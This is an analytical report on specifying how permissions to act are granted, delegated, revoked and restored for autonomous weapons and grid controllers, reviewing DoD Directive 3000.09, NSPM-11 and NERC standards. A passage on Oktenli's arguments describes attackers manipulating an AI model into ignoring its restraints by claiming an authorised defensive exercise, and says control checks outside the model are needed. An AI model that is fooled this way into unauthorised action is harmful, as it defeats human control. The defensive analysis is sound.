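# Authority-lifecycle specifications for autonomous systems in defence and infrastructure: why there is no standard, and what would count as one

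## What is an authority lifecycle, and what would it mean to specify one?

An authority lifecycle is the series of changes a permission to act goes through, from when someone grants it to when it ends. In between, the permission may pass to another person or machine, narrow when conditions worsen, or be withdrawn and later restored. This matters most for autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. An authority-lifecycle specification would define the rules for these changes precisely enough for software to enforce them and for a tester to detect violations.

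In an invented example, a captain sends a patrol drone over a valley at 14:00, under an order that runs until 16:00. The drone may search the valley and track any vehicle it finds. It may also engage a vehicle if four conditions are met: the vehicle matches a description the captain approved, it is inside a box marked on the map, the drone's position estimate is accurate enough to confirm that the vehicle is inside the box, and an operator is on the radio link and able to object.

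| Time | Event | May it search and track? | May it engage? | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | The drone finds a matching truck inside the box | Yes | Yes, unless the operator objects | The captain, at 14:00 |
| 14:31 | The link drops | The order does not cover this | No | The captain on engaging; on the rest, whoever wrote the software's default |
| 14:33 | Satellite navigation degrades | As before, though the drone may drift out of the valley | No | As before |
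| 14:40 | One clean position reading arrives | As before | No, the link is still down | As before |
| 14:41 | The link flickers back | Yes | Every condition reads as true again | Nobody, yet |

In the row for 14:31, the captain's order runs out but the drone still does something, and a programmer may have decided what that is years earlier. At 14:41 the order, read literally, lets the drone engage again, but the captain may have cancelled it at 14:35, and the truck in view may no longer be the same truck. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, describes nearly this situation with a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target. He warns of software that simply runs its failure rules backwards, so that one good reading is enough to restore the weapon's widest permissions.

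### Authority, ability, identity and responsibility

The drone is as able to fire at 14:31 as it was at 14:30; only its right to fire has changed. Bucci and Lu make the same distinction between what a system can do and what it has a legitimate right to do in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops technical specifications for digital identity. They warn engineers that without explicit controls this distinction disappears, and a system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

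Military language does not always separate authority from ability. According to the Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a US training paper and not official policy, American doctrine did not define the everyday term "authorities", whose dictionary senses include power, permission, right and ability. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines authority as "the right and power to judge, act or command", but a machine can have the power to act without the right, or the right without the power. Here, *authority* means only the right to act, given by a person or office entitled to give it. The *principal* is the person or office that grants authority and answers for its use, such as the captain in the valley. Authority is also different from an instruction. *Authorities* makes this point about rules of engagement, which set out the force that troops may use in a given situation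 without directing them to use it.

Identity is also separate from authority. Verifying which drone is contacting a network does not establish what that drone may do. People mix the two in office software when they paste their own access token into an AI agent so that it can act as them. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026), this degrades the audit trail, and nobody can withdraw the agent's access without also withdrawing the person's. A drone that logged in with the captain's credentials would create both problems.

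Legal responsibility does not transfer with authority. Under Australian Defence Force doctrine, a commander who delegates authority remains accountable for the mission and for the lives of subordinates. States are drafting a text on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. In *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's continued recognition that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. International humanitarian law likewise places its obligations on states and individuals, as Reuters notes in a report in ThePrint.

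The drone holds no legal authority, but it does hold what Oktenli calls an engineering permission state. A *permission state* is the set of actions that a system's software may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input. His article is a single-author opinion piece that reports no experiment, so it offers useful vocabulary but no findings. With this vocabulary, an engineer can describe the drone's state at 14:31 without implying that it has an officer's legal authority.

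A permission state records at best part of what the principal meant. Bucci and Lu observe that credentials and access settings reduce the richer legal and organisational arrangements behind them. The permission state can be too loose, letting the drone follow a truck over the ridge when the captain never allowed that, or too strict, stopping the drone from tracking inside the valley when the captain did allow it.

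### The stages, one by one

The captain's order is the *grant*. It names the actions, the place, the conditions and the end time.

*Delegation* passes some or all of one's authority to another person or system. Armed forces have long delegated in layers, each smaller than the one above. According to Joint Staff J7, a US combatant commander holds a form of command that cannot be delegated, but can delegate operational control. A subordinate can then receive part of that, called tactical control, which covers only the local direction of movements and manoeuvres. *Narrowing* is any such reduction in scope, whether someone makes it when delegating authority or conditions force it later.

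For machines, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of software agents, writes the first kind of narrowing as four inequalities between a parent grant and a child grant:

- permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)
- scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent)
- budget(child) ≤ remaining budget(parent)
- end time(child) ≤ end time(parent)

Suppose the patrol drone runs low on battery at 15:10 and hands over tracking of the truck to a second drone. The second drone may track the truck within the valley until 16:00 at the latest. If it needs to cross the ridge, somebody entitled to allow that must issue a new grant. When one parent has several children, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires that the children's budgets together stay within what the parent has left. If the captain allowed one shot, two drones cannot each carry permission for one. The accounting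 must also be atomic, meaning that each update is a single indivisible step, so that two drones cannot use the same shot.

The next stage is use, which requires an *enforcement point*, a component that allows or blocks an action, such as firing, before it takes effect. Bucci and Lu separate it from the component that determines whether the action is authorised. They want the check immediately before execution, since a grant that was valid at take-off may no longer be valid. If the check cannot finish, the default is to refuse. In another article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that the enforcement point must sit outside the AI model, because an enemy who controls the model's inputs may be able to make it treat a forbidden action as allowed. He wants the operator to see only a few outcomes: the system acts, hands the decision to a human, holds, or aborts.

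When the link drops and the position estimate becomes less certain, the permission state should shrink, by an amount the designers choose. Oktenli proposes that a system lose only those permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so a weapon that may no longer engage might still be allowed to navigate, keep its track or fly home. A system's *lost-contact behaviour* is what it may still do when it cannot reach its principal. The captain's order specified half of this behaviour and left the rest to the software.

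*Revocation* is the withdrawal of authority before it would have expired. It is complicated when the same permission may have come from more than one source. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a study of permissions for AI agents, gives the example of an agent that has already scheduled a data export when the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export must not run if the agent's permission depended wholly on the manager's grant, but it may run if someone else had independently granted the same permission. Software that stores only who can currently do what would hold the same data in both cases before the revocation. The drone has this problem too. If a colonel had also told it to track vehicles in the valley, cancelling the captain's order would end its permission to engage but not its permission to track. The software can apply that distinction only if it has kept a record of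 who granted what.

A cancellation can also arrive just as the action starts. Bucci and Lu regard this race as unavoidable, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether an action already under way may finish. Such gaps matter less when the delegate is human. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* says that a person who loses authority in the middle of a task stops, but an autonomous agent with no way to escalate the matter does not.

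*Restoration* is the return of authority that someone had revoked or that conditions had narrowed. This is the 14:41 problem, which Oktenli treats as the unresolved one. His rule is to reduce authority at once and restore it slowly, based on persistent evidence, independent corroboration, fresh operator input, or a mixture that suits the mission. Otherwise a system whose readings hover around a threshold will flip between permission and refusal, and an enemy with a jammer can control when this happens. This stage is easy to leave out. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's list of steps for handling delegated permissions includes obtaining authority, extending it to others, invoking it, verifying it and checking for revocation, but not restoring it.

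Finally, authority expires. In the captain's order, this happens at 16:00. A *lease* is authority that ends at a set time unless someone renews it, and it is the only form of withdrawal that works without a message getting through. An investigator will later want to reconstruct the afternoon, and Bucci and Lu insist that the record must show the authority for each action as well as the action itself.

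The same stages apply to civilian infrastructure. Imagine a software controller that may open circuit breakers on one part of a power grid to isolate a fault. The control-room engineer on shift is the principal, the grant covers six named breakers, and it lapses when the shift ends. A certificate showing that the controller can isolate faults correctly would not settle whether it may do so at this substation tonight. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, formally separates the two questions: one layer certifies what a system can do, and another authorises one robot for one class of task at one site, with a named responsible person among the evaluators. Refusing whenever in doubt is also a weaker rule on the grid. A drone that does not fire has usually done no harm, but a controller that may not open a breaker can leave a faulty line live, so its behaviour when it loses contact needs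 more thought than a blanket refusal.

### From a principle to a standard

Nearly everyone who writes about autonomous weapons wants a human to be able to stop them. How much this requirement commits anyone to depends on the kind of document it appears in. The table shows the requirement written at five levels, with invented figures.

| Level | "A human can stop it" | What a tester can do with it |
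|---|---|---|
| Ethical principle | People must remain able to stop machines that can kill. | Nothing |
| Policy | No unit may fly an armed drone unless a trained operator can halt it. The unit's commander answers for this. | Inspect orders and training records |
| Reference architecture | The operator's station sends halt commands to an enforcement point between the planning software and the weapon. | Confirm that the parts exist and connect |
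| Specification | Within 2 seconds of a valid halt command, the enforcement point blocks weapon release. After 10 seconds without contact it does the same. Only a new grant from the principal lifts the block. | Send the command a thousand times and time the response; cut the link; replay an old grant |
| Standard | The same text, which a recognised body has adopted and maintains. | Run the same tests in an independent laboratory, with results that other buyers accept |

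A *specification* is a document precise enough that two independent builders would produce compatible behaviour and a tester could find a violation. A *conformance test* is the procedure for deciding whether a system meets the specification. A specification can become a standard without any change in wording, because the difference lies in who endorses it.

The UN draft shows that wording can advance through negotiations without becoming testable. In the December 2025 version, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons asks states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Later wording put control first, and in a UN transcript the Greek delegate prefers the original order but can accept "control and human judgment". Diplomats have reasons to care about the order, but it would not change whether a drone passes a test. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous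 weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument and left open whether it will bind them. Even if a treaty made the present language binding on governments, an engineer would learn nothing more from it about 14:41.

National policy can be just as general. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Oktenli objects in the Modern War Institute that it supplies no mechanism for this.

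A reference architecture, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, gets closer by putting revocation status, an expiry and a maximum tolerated delay into every delegation record. But it leaves the rules for how software compares two scopes to later documents called profiles. Two builders could implement it correctly and still disagree on whether "follow this truck" falls within "track vehicles in the valley".

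AEGIS's *AIAM-1*, a self-published set of rules for AI agents, is worded like a specification. Its kill-switch delay "MUST NOT exceed 60 seconds", counted from the command to the point at which no node in the deployment will still accept the revoked permission. A tester can measure this delay because its start and end are defined. Sixty seconds may be too long for a weapon, since a drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in that time. No standards body backs *AIAM-1*. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's evaluation report, by contrast, reached working-group consensus in November 2026, but by its own account it does not specify a protocol.

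### Two meanings of "lifecycle"

The word "lifecycle" can cause confusion here because in defence documents it normally means the life of the system, from first study through purchase and modification to disposal. CCW GGE LAWS uses it this way when it asks for legal reviews during development and acquisition and for human control across the lifecycle of the weapon. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, a white paper from IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE, also uses it this way when it discusses human responsibility across the entire lifecycle of defence systems. A system's life runs for years, whereas the patrol drone's permission to engage the truck lasted eleven minutes, and a system that shoots down incoming missiles may hold such a permission for seconds. A single airframe could go through thousands of authority lifecycles before it is scrapped.

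A ministry can therefore promise human control across the lifecycle and keep that promise at every design review without ever deciding what happens when an intermittent link returns. The two lifecycles are still connected. Oktenli points out that a legal review need not run at machine speed, but it can examine the transition rules that will, before anyone uses the weapon. The review can do this only if someone has written those rules down.

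For each stage of the authority lifecycle (grant, delegation, narrowing, revocation, restoration and expiry), we need to establish whether any published document qualifies as a specification, which body wrote it, and what kind of machine it covers.

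## What do defence policies on autonomy require, and where do they stop?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department, from the designers of a weapon to the commander who uses it. It covers only weapons, and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. If the patrol drone hands its truck to an unarmed drone at 15:10, the directive applies only to the first drone.

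The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The captain's drone is autonomous by this definition because the captain approved a description of a type of vehicle, and a type of vehicle does not count as a specific group. Because the operator has a chance to object, the drone is "operator-supervised", which is still a kind of autonomous weapon.

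### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

| What the directive requires | Stage of the authority lifecycle | What a programme still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Grant and use | How much judgment, whose, and how long before the shot |
| Senior officials approve the weapon before development and again before fielding | A grant to the type of weapon, before any mission | What a given mission permits |
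| The weapon keeps each engagement within the commander's intended limits, or ends it, or gets operator input | Narrowing and expiry | How fast, which operator, what counts as input, what happens next |
| Trained operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Grant and revocation | Who is entitled to use them, and what happens if the command never arrives |
| Relevant personnel can audit the technology and data sources | Record | Whether the record shows who authorised each action |
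| Testers try the weapon against adversaries who adapt | Potentially every stage | Whether testers record changes in permission |

The human-judgment clause is the best known and the vaguest. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 directive without clarifying it, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint that year. The clause requires engineers to design systems that make judgment possible, while a separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. In the valley, the captain's order at 14:00 might satisfy the human-judgment clause, or the clause might require an operator who can object, or new approval before each shot. A tester with only this clause to go on could not fail any of the three designs.

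The requirements for senior review are much more definite. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The same group must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt, mainly supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking equipment rather than people. A drone that hunts trucks in a valley would not be exempt, and it would need a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected opponents took it outside the earlier approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these requirements for urgent military need.

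This review process is a small authority lifecycle, with a grant, a scope and an exception, although the approval has no end date. Reviewers approve a type of weapon, such as a model of drone, once. Their approval does not cover the eleven minutes in which one of those drones may fire at one truck. The directive does not require reviewers to ask what the software does when a lost link comes back, although a careful reviewer probably would. Outsiders cannot find out whether reviewers ask, because the department has said little about how it applies the reviews (DefenseScoop, 2026).

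The clause on ending an engagement comes closest to a rule that software could enforce. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. For example, if the truck leaves the permitted area while the drone is lining up its shot, the drone must end the engagement or get more input from its operator before firing.

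The clause leaves a lot for an engineer to decide. It sets no deadline for stopping, and "operator input" might mean a new order from the captain or a click from whoever is at the console. Ending one engagement also doesn't withdraw permission to engage, so a drone could abandon one truck and attack the next one that matches its target description.

The clause covers lost contact only by implication. If a drone has broken a limit and cannot reach anyone for input, its only remaining option is to terminate the engagement. But losing the link does not in itself break a limit. It does in the valley only because the captain made a live link one of the conditions. If another captain left that condition out, the clause would let the drone keep engaging matching trucks until 16:00 with nobody able to object.

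The previous version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), did have a rule for this moment. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, when communications degraded or failed, the weapon did not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule but covers some of the same cases through its definitions. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The review requirement establishes which officials a programme manager must consult, but it does not specify what the weapon must not do when communications fail.

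A blanket refusal to fire would not obviously satisfy the directive either. Its definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But the definition adds that minimising them does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets". Somebody has to decide how much of a system's permission to fire remains when communications degrade, and the directive is written on the assumption that the answer will vary.

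### Testing, and the table that almost does the job

The directive's testing section uses the term *state transition matrix*, which the glossary defines as a matrix that characterises a system's ability to move from one operating state to another. An operating state is a variable, or a list of variables, that reflects the system's status.

Suppose an engineer describes the patrol drone with three such variables: the link is up or down, navigation is good or bad, and engagement is allowed or blocked. That gives eight states and 56 possible moves between them. At 14:41 the drone makes one of those moves, from "link down, navigation good, engagement blocked" to "link up, navigation good, engagement allowed". Writing the move out this way makes the problem hard to miss, and a tester can try to trigger that exact move by jamming the link for a while and then stopping.

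But the directive does not require any of this. Programmes choose the variables and need not include permission among them. An entry in the matrix records that a move is possible, but need not record what evidence or whose consent the move requires. The matrix also appears only in a passage on changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, where a change to the matrix "may require" testing the whole system again.

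Newer testing rules cover the attacks in more detail. According to Oktenli's August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, DoD Manual 5000.101 directs testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to include adversarial inputs and cognitive electronic attack, and to explore failed and degraded states across the system's life. Such electronic attack is close to what the drone encounters at 14:31 and 14:33. In his reading, the department already requires these elements but has not made the permission state over time a standard measurement. He would have testers plot it during the jamming. This is one author's account of the manual, but it fits the directive, whose testing section covers whether a weapon functions as anticipated and avoids unintended engagements. A drone whose permission to fire switched on and off throughout such a test could still pass if it happened not to hit the wrong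 truck.

### The revision that was due in September

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The new version was still not public at the end of September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No revised text appears to have become public by the start of December. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest version that outsiders can read, and they cannot tell what an update has changed or will change.

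*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan for a new drone warfare headquarters to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The memo deals with organisational authority. If Congress passes no legislation for the command, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

NSPM-11 requires the updated directive to ensure that the AI systems the department adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a properly designated succession of individuals. Software is not an individual, so a drone that passes a task to a second drone does not add a link to the chain, and a person must remain the source of the second drone's permission. This principle is reasonable, but it gives the second drone no way to check who that person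 was.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would keep the patrol drone's manufacturer from grounding it over a disputed use, but the memorandum doesn't specify who inside the government may ground it, or how. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", a phrase with the same problem as "appropriate levels".

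A less noticed order may matter more. Within 120 days, the secretary and the intelligence chief were to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, including methods for "conformity verification", for White House review. If those methods become public and cover permissions, testers could use them. Much of the argument over the directive has been about other things, such as how to define degrees of autonomy, the subject of Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A better definition of autonomy would not solve the captain's problem at 14:41.

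### Targeting doctrine and Congress

The US military revised its joint targeting publication, which sets out its doctrine on choosing targets, in April 2026, while the directive was still awaiting revision. It did not announce the change. The document is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know of it through a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future in which "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" replace systems in which a human initiates each action. According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

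This reverses the default in which a human initiates each action and nothing happens until somebody grants permission. When AI initiates and a human monitors, permission is already in force and the human can only withdraw it. The human's control then depends on whether a cancellation arrives and how quickly it takes effect. Bloomberg reports that the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. The doctrine also keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use.

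A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, which is expected to end under the doctrine, so the two accounts need not conflict.

Congress has so far addressed the problem indirectly, through the defence authorization act, the annual law that sets policy for the department. In his June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes the provisions in the fiscal 2026 act as orders to develop standard frameworks for assessing AI models and to set up senior governance for advanced AI. The frameworks would help a buyer learn what a model can do, and the governance would establish who oversees it. On his description, neither addresses what a fielded system may do from minute to minute.

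The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specifies some of what that should involve. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a method of intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of target selection data and logic.

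These sentences are easier to test against than anything in the human-judgment clause. A weapon with no means of termination would fail. But a fail-safe that enables manual control works only if somebody is in a position to take control, and at 14:31 nobody is. An investigator would learn from records of selection logic why the drone picked that truck, but might not learn whether the captain's order was still in force when it did. The committee's proposed repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses could fill part of this gap over time. It would cover, for example, a weapon that regained its permission too early and almost fired.

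The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, which would make it harder to remove by memorandum. The Pentagon's operational test office, which faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, would have to check that weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

All these provisions are committee text. In mid-November, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) was still tracking the fiscal 2027 authorization as a bill. Democrats had just won both chambers, and Senator Jack Reed, whose June bill with Senator Chris Coons supplied most of the language, was in line to chair the committee from January. If the provisions are dropped from this year's act, Reed will be well placed to sponsor them next year.

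### Allied principles and an engineers' white paper

The United States has promoted its commitment to human judgment internationally through the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Under both the declaration and NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use, it should be possible to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The wording is close to the US Department of Defense's "governable" principle, which Directive 3000.09 reprints.

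That principle applies when a system shows unintended behaviour. At 14:41 the drone regains its permission to engage exactly as designed, so an operator watching for unintended behaviour would see none until the drone fired at the wrong truck, or at the right truck after the captain had called off the mission.

Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers who answer for responsible AI, and it attaches assurance duties to projects over a system's life. These administrative requirements resemble American senior review more than a rule for one mission. At the United Nations, the text has become less specific. In September, American and Russian negotiators removed a requirement that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Fakti.bg's *US,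 Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*.

The white paper on human decision-making from IEEE SA, an engineers' body, offers what its publisher calls "a granular means for identifying the technical considerations" needed to meet legal requirements in defence systems. This could help a ministry draw up a list of things to ask for. But a white paper has no conformance test, and the working group behind it lists no active standards project and no published standard.

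### A requirement without a mechanism

Oktenli's June article complains that policy, in all these documents, "describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism". He argues that nothing in the design of a fielded system guarantees that anyone exercises the required judgment before the action is over. He gives three reasons why this matters at machine speed, some stronger than others.

One is delay. If a weapon acts by default while a human watches, then any action it completes before the human can react was, in his view, taken without authority. This goes too far, because the captain authorised engagements in advance, at 14:00, and a gun that shoots down incoming missiles works under the same sort of standing permission. The operator has lost only the power to revoke that permission during those seconds. This narrower complaint is a sound criticism of Directive 3000.09, which requires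 designers to provide a way to deactivate functions but sets no time within which it must work.

He also worries that an autonomous system may take hundreds of small steps a minute, each harmless on its own, and that checking each one separately will miss what they lead to. His main example is an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model carried out most of an attack on roughly thirty organisations. The example illustrates the danger well, but it is weak evidence against the directive, which does not apply to cyber capabilities. For weapons, the directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" before fielding, but it does not require continuous checks on sequences of actions during a mission.

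His remaining reason, which also underlies his call for an enforcement point outside the model, is that attackers can manipulate a system into ignoring its own restraints. In the 2025 intrusion, they did this by telling the model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. Directive 3000.09 addresses this kind of threat by requiring anti-tamper protection, cybersecurity and AI that resists spoofing, but it does not require the permission check to sit outside the AI.

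To address these worries, Oktenli also wants a system to pause for a fixed window before a high-stakes action and abort if nobody confirms its authority in that time. He would make permission depend on what the action could damage, so a drone might collect sensor data freely but need explicit human approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. He reports no trial of any of these remedies. A pause would also be dangerous in a weapon defending against a salvo of missiles, because doing nothing can get the crew killed.

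The natural reply is that he is asking a directive to do something it was never meant to do. A directive assigns responsibilities, and Directive 3000.09 spends several pages on them. The services design the weapons, the testers test them, the Joint Chiefs write doctrine, and commanders decide how to use the result. The directive even makes someone responsible, more or less, for the missing mechanism. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of these weapons that is not AI, which would include an enforcement point outside the model. Breaking Defense similarly described the 2023 rewrite as a helpful guide to the process that imposed no major new limits.

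Setting a single time limit in a directive would also be impractical, because a ship's last-ditch defensive gun and a drone circling near a village should not lose permission after the same number of seconds. Oktenli himself accepts in his August article that requirements should fix a process and let the numbers depend on the mission.

The reply depends on programmes filling in the details well, and there is some evidence on how they apply department policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously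 monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach programmes about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

The ten officials are a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some of their projects were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo which, as the review's director pointed out, is not a department instruction, so programmes may take a binding directive more seriously. Some weapon's unpublished requirements may already contain an excellent rule for returning links, but builders on other programmes can't reuse a rule they can't see, and outside testers can't use it to decide what to look for.

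So the reply is a good argument against setting one number for every programme, but a much weaker one against requiring each programme to state its own rules. The department could order every programme to state, in the same format, how long its weapon may go on engaging after it loses contact, who can cancel that permission, and who can restore it. Each programme could still decide its own answers.

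## What do the rules for infrastructure require, and where do they stop?

Directive 3000.09 sets no deadline for withdrawing permission, but the rules for the North American electricity grid set several, and companies can be penalised for missing them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them mandatory in the United States by approving them. They are standards in the sense used earlier, because a recognised body maintains them and an auditor can find a violation. But they govern organisations, their staff and their accounts, and give engineers little guidance on what a piece of software may do by itself.

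### Who may give an order on the grid

NERC's *TOP-001-6* sets out who can give orders to whom in the daily running of the grid. A transmission operator is the organisation responsible for the high-voltage lines in an area, and a balancing authority keeps generation and demand equal. Each must keep its area reliable by acting itself or by issuing Operating Instructions to others. A power plant's operator must comply with an instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it cannot comply, it must tell whoever issued the instruction.

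An auditor can check this. The standard accepts operator logs and voice recordings as evidence, and a plant that refused an instruction on safety grounds must produce the safety requirement it relied on. These records show who ordered an action as well as what happened, and an investigator would want the same kind of record after the patrol drone's flight.

Transmission operators and balancing authorities must obey each other's instructions. If those instructions conflict, a reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region, can settle the matter, because both must follow its instructions under IRO-001-4, which NERC filed for approval in 2015. Three people can resolve a conflict this way on a telephone call, but an automated controller that received two contradictory commands would need software that specified whose commands take priority.

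*TOP-001-6* also contains a working example of what Oktenli suggests for weapons, a rule that fixes the procedure and lets the number vary. Exceeding certain limits on the grid could destabilise a whole region. A transmission operator must not exceed any of these limits for longer than the maximum duration set for that limit.

The standard also requires control centres to have redundant data links, test them every 90 days, and start restoring redundancy within two hours of a failed test. They must give notice of any unplanned outage of control equipment or its communication channels that lasts 30 minutes or more. The operators on shift must have authority to approve planned outages of this equipment, so a maintenance crew should not be able to cut off their monitoring without asking. These rules make a lost link less likely and ensure that people hear about it, but they do not specify what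 a controller at a remote substation may do until the link returns.

Nor does an Operating Instruction carry a built-in end, unlike a train's movement authority, which runs out at a set point on the track.

### When a worker leaves

The clearest rules on revocation are in NERC's *CIP-004-7*, which covers access to the computer systems that run the grid. Its deadlines depend on the type of access and why the person is losing it.

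| What has happened | What the utility must remove or change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's employment ends | Unescorted physical access and interactive remote access | 24 hours after the termination |
| The worker's employment ends | Access to protected information about the systems | End of the next calendar day |
| The worker moves to another job | Individual accounts and physical access no longer needed | End of the day after the utility decides they are not needed |
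| The worker's employment ends (high-impact systems) | The worker's own user accounts | 30 calendar days |
| Either (high-impact systems) | Passwords the worker knew for shared accounts | 30 calendar days, or longer in documented extenuating circumstances |

Under the 24-hour rule, a dismissed engineer loses her authority to enter the control room at once, but the utility has a day to remove her ability to enter. NERC notes that removing this ability may differ from deleting all of a person's access rights, which is why her account on a high-impact system may remain for 30 days after her badge and remote login stop working.

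The standard also requires utilities to authorise access based on need, check every calendar quarter that everyone with active access has an authorisation record, and review account privileges at least once every 15 calendar months.

The deadlines are hard to meet. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. Its undated article on outside vendors, *Enforcement Explained*, reports "many noncompliances" with the 24-hour rule in the previous version of the standard. A utility presumably cannot start removing a contractor's access until somebody tells it that the contractor has lost his job. The same problem arises in software when one organisation grants authority and another has to enforce its withdrawal.

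Version 7 took effect on 1 January 2024, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2024). FERC (2026) approved version 8 in March, in an order that took effect on 26 May. Under the implementation plan, version 8 becomes binding in July 2028. Utilities may adopt it sooner, and the first date for doing so was in late November 2026.

NERC's *CIP-004-8* keeps the same time limits and applies them to more systems, including some shared virtual hardware. Its remote access rules now cover some medium-impact systems that have no routable connection to outside networks. Physical access at those sites stays exempt from the 24-hour limit, as it was under version 7. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2024) explains that changing the physical security at such a site may require a visit. A deadline for revoking access can't be shorter than the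 time it takes to reach whatever enforces it, whether that is the lock on a substation gate or the software on a drone whose radio signal is blocked by a hill.

### The controller outlives its principal

The software controller in the earlier example may open six named breakers until the end of a shift. If the engineer who authorised it is dismissed at noon, halfway through the shift, *CIP-004-7* requires the utility to disable her badge and remote login by noon the next day. No deadline applies to the permission she gave the controller. The utility might want that permission to end with her employment, pass to whoever takes over her duties, or run until the shift ends. Any of these could be sensible, but the standard does not require the utility to pick one.

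A utility could try to bring the controller under the rules by giving it an account. The account's privileges would then arguably come up for review every 15 months, but the permission is meant to last only eight hours. The 24-hour rule would still not fit, because NERC's current glossary limits interactive remote access to access that a person initiates and excludes communication between systems. Much of the rest of the standard, such as the training course and the seven-year criminal records check, makes no sense for software.

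The standard covers some grid equipment that acts by itself, including schemes that disconnect at least 300 megawatts of customer demand "without human operator initiation". NERC calls these schemes "last ditch efforts" to save the grid. The standard treats them as assets to protect from unauthorised access. Other documents cover what they may do and on whose authority.

FERC's order also shows why rules about permission would be hard to add to infrastructure in practice. Much grid equipment is old or has very limited software. Under the approved standards, a utility whose device cannot perform a required action may invoke a "per system capability" exception and choose another safeguard. The Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade group, gave protective relays as an example of equipment that will increasingly need exceptions as security requirements advance.

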